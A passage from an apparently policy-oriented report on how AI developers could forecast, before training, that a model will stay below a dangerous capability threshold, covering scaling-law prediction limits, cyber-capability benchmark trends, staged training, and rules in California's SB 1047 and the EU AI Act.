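To predict a strong model's score on the harder task, this method needs that model's scores on the standard benchmarks, which exist only after training. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks from much weaker models, but they had to put GPT-4's own benchmark scores into the formula. This part of their work also had only three held-out results, GPT-4 on both collections and Claude 2 on one. They showed that different abilities rise together, which is useful to someone testing a finished model. To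 make a claim before training, a developer would first have to use compute to forecast the factors underlying the benchmark scores. Pimpale and colleagues add that a forecast based on one model family's compute leaves out better methods developed elsewhere and would underestimate future models.

The factors also depend on which benchmarks go into them. Three factors may describe performance on eight common tests very well, but an ability such as breaking into a network could depend on something those tests don't measure.

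### From release date to agent scores

Pimpale and colleagues, from the MATS research programme and the evaluation group Apollo Research, compared six methods of predicting what the best AI agents would be able to do at a given date, using 38 models and six benchmarks. Some methods predicted the benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. The others first predicted a general measure of ability and then used an S-curve to convert it into a score. That measure was either the main shared factor from Ruan and colleagues' method or the model's Elo rating, which comes from a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. A model rated 100 Elo points above another should win about 64% of the comparisons between them.

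The table gives each method's root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the shared factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo for their actual forecasts because both are public for almost all frontier models. They warn that they had few frontier models to test on and that some test periods lasted only two months. The error of 9.5 points is therefore a weak guide to how far off a forecast for the following year might be.

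The two best methods start from the release date, probably because the date reflects better training techniques as well as growing compute. But a release date doesn't help set a limit for one planned model, because delaying a finished model's release by a year would raise its predicted score without changing the model.

The forecasts were for January 2026 scores on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix, Cybench is a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench tests AI research engineering on a scale where human experts score 1.

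| Benchmark | Best score in the data, simple setup | Forecast, simple setup | Forecast, best elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 34% | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 20% | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.51 | 0.73 | none |

The two forecasts for SWE-bench are far apart because elicitation affects scores so much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the researchers' simple software and 62.2% with the best public software.

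By January 2026, Anthropic had reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best results at the time. The forecast for the best elicitation was therefore about six points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had instead expected their forecast to be too low, because their data came mostly from before reasoning models and they thought the new methods might speed up progress.

Faults in the benchmark may explain part of the miss. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that fixed every bug correctly would score at most about 84%, but the forecasters' curve allowed for scores up to 100%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training,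 which would raise their scores. With these faults, a six-point miss is weak evidence about whether models improved more slowly than expected.

The Cybench forecast is harder to check. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the challenges it was tested on, but a challenge counted as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. A model with a 15% chance of solving each challenge on a single attempt would solve about 99% of them that way, so this result can't show whether 66% was a good forecast for single attempts.

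Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, but their 95% range, August 2025 to May 2033, was so wide that almost no result could have contradicted the forecast.

### A steady index and a faster cyber trend

Broad measures of ability have been easier to extrapolate than any single benchmark. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, and the best model's score has risen steadily since 2024, by 14 to 15 points a year. But this steady trend is weak evidence about any one ability. In a simple average of 20 tests, a rise from 0% to 100% on one test adds only five points to the average.

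Progress in hacking has been less steady. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced models, estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its cyber tasks. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gave the same doubling time for some cyber tasks.

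AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the institute had cut its estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks models can do from eight months to 4.7 months. A revision of this size can change whether a forecast stays below a limit. If a developer has a model that can do 16-minute tasks, it might claim that its model a year later will stay below one hour. The new model would reach 45 minutes at the eight-month rate, which is within the limit, but 94 minutes at the 4.7-month rate, which is over it.

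In May 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI had been careful not to call its curve a prediction, and it couldn't tell whether these models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Before they appeared, the 4.7-month estimate had looked robust because leaving out any one model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check can show that a past trend doesn't depend on one unusual model, but the trend may still change.

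The tests had also become so easy that they could not measure how far ahead the new models were. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a task length.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, that used 291 tasks. The firm found that the length of task models could do half the time had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. Raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens increased that length from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At one doubling every 5.7 months, models would take about ten months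 to improve that much.

A model can also change after its first test while keeping the same name. After reporting on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version of it. That version became the first model to solve Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated company networks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If a forecast gives only the model's name, readers can't tell which version it covers.

### Where experts expected less

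People who forecast by judgement have made the same kind of error. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, compared experts' forecasts of AI progress with later results. Experts had forecast a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of hard programming-contest problems, and models reached 33%. The institute cautions about the problem sets, so the gap may not be exactly 19 points, but the experts seem to have expected too little.

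AISI's prediction was more clearly wrong. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute predicted no model released in 2026 would break through. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its attempts. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

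The network was easier to attack than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI's review had missed the mistake. The models still had to get in without any passwords, but nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on the network as designed. AISI may therefore have misjudged the difficulty of its test as well as the models' abilities.

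Other test conditions make the result weaker evidence about real companies. There were no human defenders, one of the standard Windows protections was off, and the network was small and had no cloud services. But AISI knew about these conditions when it made its prediction, so they don't excuse the error. AISI also tested the models with their safeguards disabled, but that doesn't matter for a claim about what a model *can* do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI asks readers to treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" and expects that the models can do more than this.

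### Which errors would have broken a bound claim

The table separates forecasts about named models from forecasts about the best model in the whole field.

| Forecast | About | Made | Basis | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on program code | GPT-4 | Shortly after training began | Models with at most 1/10,000 of the compute | Very close | No clear error |
| Pass rates on 149 HumanEval problems | GPT-4 | Before training ended | Models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute | Close for five of six groups | Too high on the easiest group |
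| Scores on supposedly emergent tasks | 20 later models | May 2024 | Older models, and each new model's benchmark scores | Close | No clear error |
| 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 | The field | 2025 | Release dates and Elo ratings | 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 | Too high |
| 66% on Cybench in January 2026 | The field | 2025 | Release dates and Elo ratings | Nearly 100%, but with 30 attempts | Unclear |
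| Cyber task length doubles every 8 months | The field | November 2025 | AISI's tests | 4.7 months by February 2026 | Too low |
| Cyber task length doubles every 4.7 months | The field | February 2026 | AISI's tests | Two models well above the trend by May | Too low |
| No model released in 2026 solves Zero Energy | The field | Before the November 2026 tests | AISI's judgement | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it | Too low |

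If a forecast is too high, the model still stays below a limit set at that forecast. If OpenAI had promised that GPT-4 would do no better than predicted on the easiest programming problems, it would have kept its promise. The same is true of a promise that no model would exceed 87% on SWE-bench in January 2026. The forecasts that were clearly too low all concern cyber capabilities, where a regulator would most want the limit to hold. AISI publicises its results partly because they are surprising, so this short list may exaggerate how often cyber forecasts fail. But AISI revised its trend upwards and new models exceeded the revised trend within a few months, which selective publicity does not easily explain.

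A forecast can be wrong about the field but right about one developer's model. A reliable upper limit for the field would cover every developer, because if no model can break into a certain kind of network, a particular planned model can't either. But the field can exceed a limit while most models stay below it. AISI's prediction about the field failed, yet its tests would not have contradicted a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol would be unable to solve Zero Energy.

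A developer also knows things about its own model that an outside forecaster does not, such as its data, compute and training recipe. This should make its forecasts more accurate, but a previous model's failures are still not reliable evidence that the next model will fail. GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely on Zero Energy. If OpenAI had taken this as evidence that GPT-6 Astra would succeed in less than 20% of attempts, it would have been wrong by a wide margin. Astra succeeded in all eleven completed runs, which implies a success rate of at least 76% (at 95% confidence).

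There are few public forecasts for named models. Even with a known training recipe and a series of smaller models to work from, forecasters underestimated Marin's mixture-of-experts model and the GSM8K score of Marin's largest Delphi model. None of these forecasts, including OpenAI's for GPT-4, was about a dangerous ability.

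## Turning a forecast into an upper limit that can be checked

A developer whose best estimate is that its model will solve 10 of 100 intrusion exercises has not shown that the model will solve fewer than 20. It has to work out how far above the estimate the score could be, and commit to that figure before training. Statistical methods can handle part of this calculation, but none of them covers an ability that appears suddenly. There are also too few past forecasts about frontier models to show that limits with a stated 2% chance of being exceeded are exceeded only 2% of the time.

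The developer could proceed like this:

1. Choose a test that any system able to do the real harm would pass.
2. Give every model in the ladder the strongest elicitation that the claim permits.
3. Fit a curve and calculate an upper prediction limit for one new model.
4. Repeat this with other curves that fit about equally well, allow for variation between seeds, and keep the highest limit.
5. Add a margin for whatever the small models cannot reveal.
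6. Record the forecast and the method with an outside party before training.
7. List the changes that would void the claim.

If the limit comes out above the threshold, the developer has to plan a less capable model.

### The test and the elicitation

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out how a developer might argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. When the developer replaces a claim about real attacks with a claim about a test, they call for a separate claim that the test is representative. The evidence might be expert opinion or the test results of people whose skill is known. They would start with the least sophisticated abilities that could do harm, such as helping someone without technical training work as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. A model that can't do that is unlikely to be dangerous in more demanding ways.

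To support an upper limit, the developer needs evidence that low scorers can't do the real task, so it should test people who can. If 30 teams that have broken into real networks all solve at least 20 exercises, up to about 9.5% of such teams could still score lower (at 95% confidence). An AI might also break in by a route none of the teams would use.

The 2% in the invented claim is the chance of a high score, not of a real break-in. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative threshold for risk because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably.

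Clymer and colleagues recommend eliciting a model's capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations of the task. If the model still fails, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task in the ways demonstrated. A failed attempt at reinforcement learning is weaker evidence. The developer also has to show that the testers are about as good as real attackers at finding effective software for the model, though they don't have to find the best possible software. The small models used for the forecast need the same elicitation.

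### A limit for the next model

A confidence interval for the curve describes how precisely the developer knows the average result of its recipe at a given scale. A prediction limit applies to one new model, which may do better than the average. If the errors follow a bell curve, the upper limit is

u = m + k × √(s_c² + s_r²)

where m is the best estimate, s_c is the standard deviation of the error in the curve, and s_r is the standard deviation of individual runs around the curve. For a 2% chance of error, k is about 2.05.

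Suppose that m is 10 exercises, s_c is 1 and s_r is 5. The prediction limit is 20.5, which is above the threshold of 20, so the claim fails even though the upper confidence limit for the curve is only 12.1. Training more small models would reduce s_c, but the prediction limit would still be 20.3 even if the curve were known exactly. If the developer has estimated s_r from only five repeated runs, k rises to 3.0 and the prediction limit to about 25.

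Many published ranges leave out part of this uncertainty. Researchers often use the bootstrap, which means redrawing the data at random many times, refitting the curve each time, and reporting how much the predictions vary. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) points out that this measures the spread of the fits but leaves out the scatter of new runs and any error from using the wrong formula. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) gives 95% intervals for its forecast errors, but states that they don't include variation between seeds or uncertainty in the fitted laws. Such intervals can help compare formulas, but a reviewer shouldn't accept them as prediction limits.

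A small average error doesn't establish an upper limit either, because the average can be small even when a few forecasts are far too low. One forecasting method might always miss by 2 points, while another is exactly right 95% of the time and 40 points too low the other 5%. Both have an average error of 2 points, but if the best estimate is 10, the actual result would exceed a limit of 20 in 5% of the second method's forecasts and in none of the first's.

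Bryant and Liu calculate limits with conformal prediction, which uses a method's own past errors and doesn't assume a bell curve. For extrapolation to more compute, it works like this:

1. Sort the small models by compute.
2. Fit the formula to the cheapest 40% of them.
3. Predict the losses of the models above the cut, and record each error as the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the actual loss.
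4. Move the cut up by 5% of the models and repeat, stopping when it passes 85%.
5. Sort all the errors and read off the value that only the chosen share of them exceeds.

Positive errors are the dangerous ones because they mean the model turned out better than predicted. If 2% of the errors exceed 0.03, the developer should lower its loss forecast by about 3%. In the earlier example, where a model succeeds half the time at a loss of 1.80, this raises the predicted success rate at 10²⁶ FLOP from 9% to about 25%.

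Bryant and Liu's limits allow a 5% miss rate on each side. A one-sided limit with a 2% miss rate requires at least 49 past errors, and with exactly 49, the limit equals the largest error. Their procedure predicts many of the same runs several times, so 49 of its errors provide less information than errors from 49 independent forecasts would.

Conformal prediction assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that the new error is like one more draw from the same collection. Bryant and Liu make this more plausible by always predicting larger runs from smaller ones. But the planned run is larger than every run that produced those errors, and the assumption fails if the curve bends before the planned size.

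### Rival curves and repeated runs

On the four published ladders that Mlodozeniec and Frei examined, the standard procedure produced curves whose mismatch with the data was 2% to 180% larger than the smallest possible. Their algorithm finds the range of near-best curves by dividing the possible parameters into boxes and calculating the smallest mismatch that any curve in each box could have. It discards boxes that can't contain a good enough fit and splits the rest into smaller boxes. The developer should run the algorithm with several formulas and use the lowest loss that any of them allows.

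Other methods give a range of forecasts but exclude the most dangerous possibility, which is that the trend changes beyond the observed data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* describes a neural network trained on millions of artificial curves, some with up to three bends, to produce a probability distribution for later results. When the visible part of a training curve was falling, however, the researchers never placed another bend in the hidden part, because they thought it would be too hard to predict and allowing for it would make the ranges too wide. Excluding such bends is sensible for planning a budget, but a developer claiming an upper limit has to allow for them. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, the uncertainty band widens with the logarithm of the distance from the data, but the method also assumes that the same power law continues.

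Repeating a training run can give a different result by chance. Bryant and Liu examined an older collection in which 18 combinations of model size and data had more than one run. The losses were usually close, with a median spread of 0.027, but in three combinations they differed by 0.17 to 0.36. On the invented loss curve at 10²⁶ FLOP, even the median spread is equivalent to about 2.5 times more compute. Most models in that collection were trained on the same text repeatedly, so frontier runs may vary less. If scores form two clusters, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the limit has to lie above the upper cluster unless the developer can show that fewer than 2% of runs fall in it.

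The table adds these allowances to the invented forecast one at a time.

| What the developer has allowed for so far | Upper limit, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (best estimate) | 10 |
| Uncertainty about the curve | 12.1 |
| Variation between runs | 20.5 |
| A rival curve with a best estimate of 14 | 24.5 |
| A margin of 10 points for elicitation that nobody has tried | 34.5 |

The last line is a judgement, because no data exist about methods that nobody has tried. The developer should fix the margin and its reasons before fitting any curve, or it will be tempted to choose whatever margin keeps the total below 20. Stating the margin as a compute-equivalent gain may be clearer, because the same improvement adds few points where the score curve is flat and many where it is steep.

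### Limits taken from existing models

A developer or reviewer can look at how high models with a given amount of compute have scored, instead of training a ladder. Zhang, Jin and colleagues did this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), with about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models stay below. They fitted an S-curve, penalizing a score above the curve 49 times as much as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve up until about 2% of the scores lie above it.

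A curve meant to lie above 98% of models was fitted to models from one period and checked against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of 98%. That is good enough for planning, but if only 96% of models fall below the curve, twice as many exceed it as a 98% limit allows. On a set of difficult maths problems, newer models exceeded the curve too often. In a separate fit for that test, the score that 98% of models with 13 billion parameters were estimated to fall below rose from 3% for the oldest models in the data to 94% for the newest, so a limit based on size alone would have failed badly.

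This method is weaker evidence for a frontier run, because Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models only within the range of compute that both groups covered. A frontier developer's model is also not a random draw from their population of models. A company with unusually good methods should expect its model to score near the top, so the model's chance of exceeding the 98% level may be much more than 2%. But a reviewer can still use the curve to quickly reject a limit that is below what existing models with similar compute already score.

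### Recording the forecast and voiding it

Marin and Howe both registered forecasts before training, though Howe's only record was his own repository. A regulator should want someone other than the developer to hold the record. It should contain the small models' results, the code for the fit, the rival curves, the margin, the test conditions and the final limit. It should also include any forecasts the developer made and dropped, so that the developer can't submit only the most favourable one.

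Because a fitted curve describes only one recipe, the developer should agree in advance that its claim lapses if:

- it uses more compute, or divides the compute differently between model size and data
- it changes the training data, or trains on the outputs of a model missing from the annex
- it changes the architecture, or adds a post-training method that it didn't apply to the ladder
- anyone publishes or steals the parameters
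- test exercises turn up in the training data
- a new elicitation method raises the scores of existing models beyond the margin

Engineers make many small changes during a long run, and training a new ladder of small models for each one would be impractical. The developer could instead name the kinds of change it expects, and retrain one or two small models with each change to check that their results stay within the forecast range. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking a safety case after approval and revoke the approval if new evidence undermines it.

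### How many successes would prove the method

A developer might argue that its limits have always held before. If each forecast is independent and has the same probability p of a breach, the chance of n forecasts without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest breach rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Forecasts without a breach | Highest plausible breach rate |
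|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A method that fails one time in ten would still succeed twenty times in a row about 12% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the breach rate is at most 2%, the developer needs 149 forecasts without a breach, or 236 with one breach. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe, and showing a breach rate that low would take 2,995 forecasts without a breach.

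There are far too few frontier training runs to collect 149 forecasts soon enough. If the whole industry made ten runs a year and registered a limit for each, it would take about 15 years, and the training methods from the first year would be obsolete by then.

The runs are also too alike to count as independent. Developers train similar designs on much of the same text and copy each other's improvements, so a single advance such as reasoning training could push many models past their limits at once. If the outcomes of 20 forecasts have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, they contain roughly as much information as four independent forecasts, and a breach rate as high as 53% remains plausible. Results from ten tests of the same model are also correlated, so ten limits on those tests don't count as ten independent forecasts.

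Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, account for similarities between models in the same family by giving each family its own hidden level of ability. In their theory, the estimates become accurate as the number of families grows, with the number of models per family fixed. They also caution that the families are not a random sample of all possible families. A track record of forecasts has the same weakness, because the next frontier model may be of a kind that the record doesn't include.

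A company could easily make 299 forecasts about small models. These would show that the method works at that scale, but the company would still have to assume that forecasts about large models have errors of the same size.

### Raising compute in stages

A developer can avoid one long extrapolation by increasing compute in small steps and making a new forecast at each one. The two invented loss curves that agreed on models of up to 10²¹ FLOP differ by about 0.02 at 10²² FLOP and by 0.11 at 10²⁶ FLOP. By training a model with 10²² FLOP, the developer may be able to tell which curve is right before the difference becomes large.

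Before each stage, the developer registers an upper limit for the next checkpoint, which here means either a separate model or a saved copy of the main one. It trains to that point, applies the full permitted elicitation, and runs the test. It stops if either of these happens:

- The result exceeds the limit for that checkpoint, even if it is far below the danger threshold.
- The updated limit for the next checkpoint reaches the danger threshold.

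Suppose the developer in the earlier example believes that a model succeeds half the time at a loss of 1.80, but the true figure is 1.95. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer expects fewer than one success in 500 trials and sets the limit at three successes. The model succeeds about 14 times, so the developer stops after using 1% of the planned compute, when the success rate is 2.9%. If the developer had waited for the success rate to reach the 20% threshold, training would have continued to about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

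Smaller steps need more forecasts and, if the developer trains a separate model at each step, more compute.

| Increase per step | Forecasts needed from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP | Compute for the intermediate models, as a share of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 | 11% |
| 3.2 times | 6 | 46% |
| 2 times | 10 | 100% |

Testing copies from a single run takes less compute, but an unfinished model usually performs worse than a finished one trained with the same compute, because developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the loss. In three of their experiments, Bryant and Liu kept the learning rate constant in the main run, copied the model at chosen points, and lowered the rate only in the copies. A developer could do the same and then post-train each copy before testing it. This works best for the last tenfold increase in compute or so, because early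 in its run a very large model has seen little data for its size and follows a different curve from small models that have finished training.

The stopping rule will sometimes halt a safe run. With six stages and a 2% chance of a false alarm at each, the chance of at least one is about 11%. A company that has paid for most of a run will want to find reasons to dismiss an alarm, so the rule should require a new forecast and outside approval before training resumes. Testing alone would take about a year if the outside team in the invented claim gets its 60 days at each of the six stages.

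Staging gives much less protection against a sudden gain, which can appear in full between two closely spaced checkpoints, as in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments. With twofold steps, the dangerous model was trained with at most twice the compute of one that passed its test, but this bound on compute doesn't limit its capabilities. The developer should therefore treat each checkpoint as possibly dangerous, secure its parameters against theft, and test it in isolation. Staging still helps because training stops soon after the jump instead of continuing to 100 times the compute.

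### Assumptions the developer should declare

In their 2024 paper, Barnett and Thiergart ask developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify each one, and submit the justifications to outside experts. They list seven assumptions for forecasts whose warning signs are precursor abilities, such as carrying out single steps of a break-in.

| Assumption | What it means for the cyber claim | Can a developer justify it, according to Barnett and Thiergart? |
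|---|---|---|
| The developer has considered every relevant threat | It has thought of stolen passwords as well as software flaws | Perhaps later for misuse by people; not for an AI acting on its own |
| The tests measure the precursor abilities | Exercises on single steps resemble the real steps | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for an AI acting on its own |
| The precursors are necessary | No model can break in without these steps | Not rigorously at present |
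| Evaluators elicit the precursors fully | A failed step means that the model can't do it | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for an AI acting on its own |
| A large enough compute gap separates the precursors from the danger | At least one checkpoint falls between them | No |
| Evaluators track everything that improves models | The record covers data, design and methods as well as compute | Possibly, if developers report honestly |
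| The forecasts are accurate | A 2% limit fails at most 2% of the time | The necessary track records don't exist |

Barnett and Thiergart would halt high-risk development unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. If the seven assumptions were independent, each would need a probability of about 99.7% for all of them to hold with 98% probability. They say several currently lack adequate justification, so the rule would stop any high-risk project that depends on those.

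A developer that forecasts the score on whole break-ins doesn't need precursors, so it can drop the assumptions about their necessity and about the compute gap. It must instead declare that it assumes the curve has no bend before the planned run, past errors are representative of future ones, and the variation between seeds in small models indicates the variation in the large one. The first assumption is the hardest to justify.

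### Systems far below the limit

Some systems need hardly any of this analysis. If the cancer-scan network in Miotti's example returns only the probability of a tumour, it can't send commands to another computer, however low its loss falls. A reviewer has to inspect the output, the training data and the surrounding software, but doesn't need a scaling law. This argument covers only the named capability. A protein-design model may also be unable to break into a network but still be close to a limit on biological weapons.

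A general model can also be far below a limit. In the example where a model succeeds half the time at a loss of 1.80, a frontier model planned at 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 4.7 times as much compute to reach the 20% threshold. If the combined errors have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2), the model has a 9% chance of crossing the threshold.

A small model planned at 4.7 × 10²² FLOP is below the threshold by a factor of 10,000, so its developer can misjudge the curve badly and still be right that the model will stay below the limit. Even a gain equivalent to 3,900 times more training compute, the highest that Davidson and colleagues estimated for any post-training method, would not take the model over the threshold. The frontier developer, by contrast, would need a forecast far more accurate than any researchers have demonstrated for a dangerous ability.

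### Grounds for rejecting a claim

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that completing a documentation checklist doesn't connect evidence to a claim. It recommends independent assessment where the consequences are severe, the assumptions are contested, or an institution's incentives threaten credible review. All three conditions apply to a frontier developer. Clymer and colleagues would also have the regulator review a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. The list below therefore gives reasons to reject a claim, and a claim that avoids them all may still be wrong.

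- The developer doesn't state the capability, the threshold, the permitted elicitation, the probability of error or the expiry date.
- It has no evidence that a low score on the test rules out the real harm.
- It elicited the small models less thoroughly than the claim allows for the planned one.
- It offers a best estimate, an average error or a confidence interval for the curve in place of a prediction limit.
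- It fitted only one formula, or withheld some of its training runs.
- It trained one model per size and made no allowance for different seeds.
- All its small models scored zero, and it has no tested way to predict when the score will rise.
- It extrapolates further than anyone has successfully tested the method on a similar ability.
- Its limit is below the scores of existing models with similar compute.
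- It has no margin for new elicitation methods, or chose the margin after seeing the forecast.
- It registered the forecast after training began, or kept the only copy.
- It relies on a track record too short, or too uniform, to support the stated probability of error.
- It plans to train in stages but can overrule its own stopping rule.
- It left an assumption undeclared, or outside experts found a justification inadequate.
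- It has changed the recipe since making the forecast and hasn't checked the effect.

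## What laws and company policies accept as an advance prediction

California's legislature and the European Union have written rules under which a developer could argue, before training a model, that it would be too weak to need the full set of precautions. California dropped its rule in 2024, while the European one is in force. Both rules accept a comparison with existing models instead of an absolute limit on what the new model can do. AI companies' own policies rely mainly on repeated tests, and some proposals avoid predicting capabilities by capping training compute.

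### California's determination before training

The first versions of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came close to requiring developers to claim, before training a model, that it would stay below a stated limit. The version of 8 April applied to "covered models", which were those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or expected to perform about as well. Before training one, a developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination". It could do so only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, allowing for a reasonable safety margin and for modifications after training.

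The bill's hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and helping someone do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A capability counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without the model. It counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out, so the bill covered elicitation better than many later policies do. But the bill gave no figure for the safety margin or the acceptable probability of error.

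A developer could make the determination if its planned model would score lower than a reference model on all the relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The reference could be a model too small for the bill to cover that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, or a covered model that already had its own determination.

Meeting this test is much easier than showing that a model will stay below an absolute limit. The developer doesn't have to know at what score a model becomes dangerous, only that its model will be weaker than one people can already examine. The test's weak point is the word "general". Owen's forecasts were much less accurate for single tasks than for overall scores. A model trained heavily on security data could be weaker overall than its reference model but better at breaking into networks.

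The developer had to certify the basis for its determination under penalty of perjury. A developer that had made a "good faith error" still complied with the bill if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had taken the precautions required for other covered models. This gave developers a reason to admit a bad forecast, but the deadline was short. In the invented cyber claim, the outside team would be only halfway through its 60 days of testing after 30 days. Protection against theft was also one of the skipped precautions, so anyone who stole the parameters before the developer noticed its mistake would still have them.

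A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train its model, but it first had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that named specific tests. It could then test the finished model and make the determination. The bill forbade training only if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

By 5 June, the California Legislature had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. A developer claiming the exemption had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would lack hazardous capabilities, a standard that did not require full or practical certainty under the bill. The planned model no longer had to score lower than the reference model on every benchmark, as long as its general capability was no greater. The rule on honest mistakes stayed the same.

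### Why California dropped it

Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption. Its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) called it confusing to ask developers for an assessment before the model exists. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and described a "catch-22" in which a developer has to train a model to test it, but can't train the model until it determines that the model qualifies.

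The bill allowed a developer without an exemption to train a model as long as it took the required precautions. The Chamber was therefore wrong that the bill prevented training, though it was right that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist. Its objection would hold against a rule like ControlAI's, which makes the safety case a condition of developing the system at all.

The committee's other reason was that the bill treated all models above a certain amount of compute as inherently risky, so exempting some of them made little sense. This is a better argument, but it doesn't account for the developers for whom the exemption was most useful. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, praised the exemption for sparing harmless models, because a developer whose model was less capable than others already known to be safe only had to point that out. *Thoughts on SB 1047* likewise predicted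 that most developers would claim the exemption immediately, while those whose models might be stronger than any exempt model would have to take precautions first.

The exemption would have been of little use at first. According to the committee, the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth of the compute needed for a model to be covered. The developer of the first covered model would therefore have had to predict that it would be no more capable than models trained with roughly a tenth of its compute. Once one developer had trained and tested a covered model, others could have used it as a reference.

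Under the committee's version, a developer still had to give an assurance before training, but it was about risk, so it could rest on safeguards as well as on abilities the model would lack. The developer also had to assess the finished model before using or releasing it. For a first violation, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour. Injunctions, damages and an order to shut the model down were available only if there had been harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

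Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objects to thresholds based on cost and compute because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. The bill no longer contained the exemption, so the veto wasn't a judgement on advance predictions. Newsom also said he wouldn't settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". That could describe the kind of forecasting discussed here, but he didn't say who should do the analysis or how.

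### The European presumption and how to rebut it

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They have to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes that they do if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses that threshold or the developer learns that it will.

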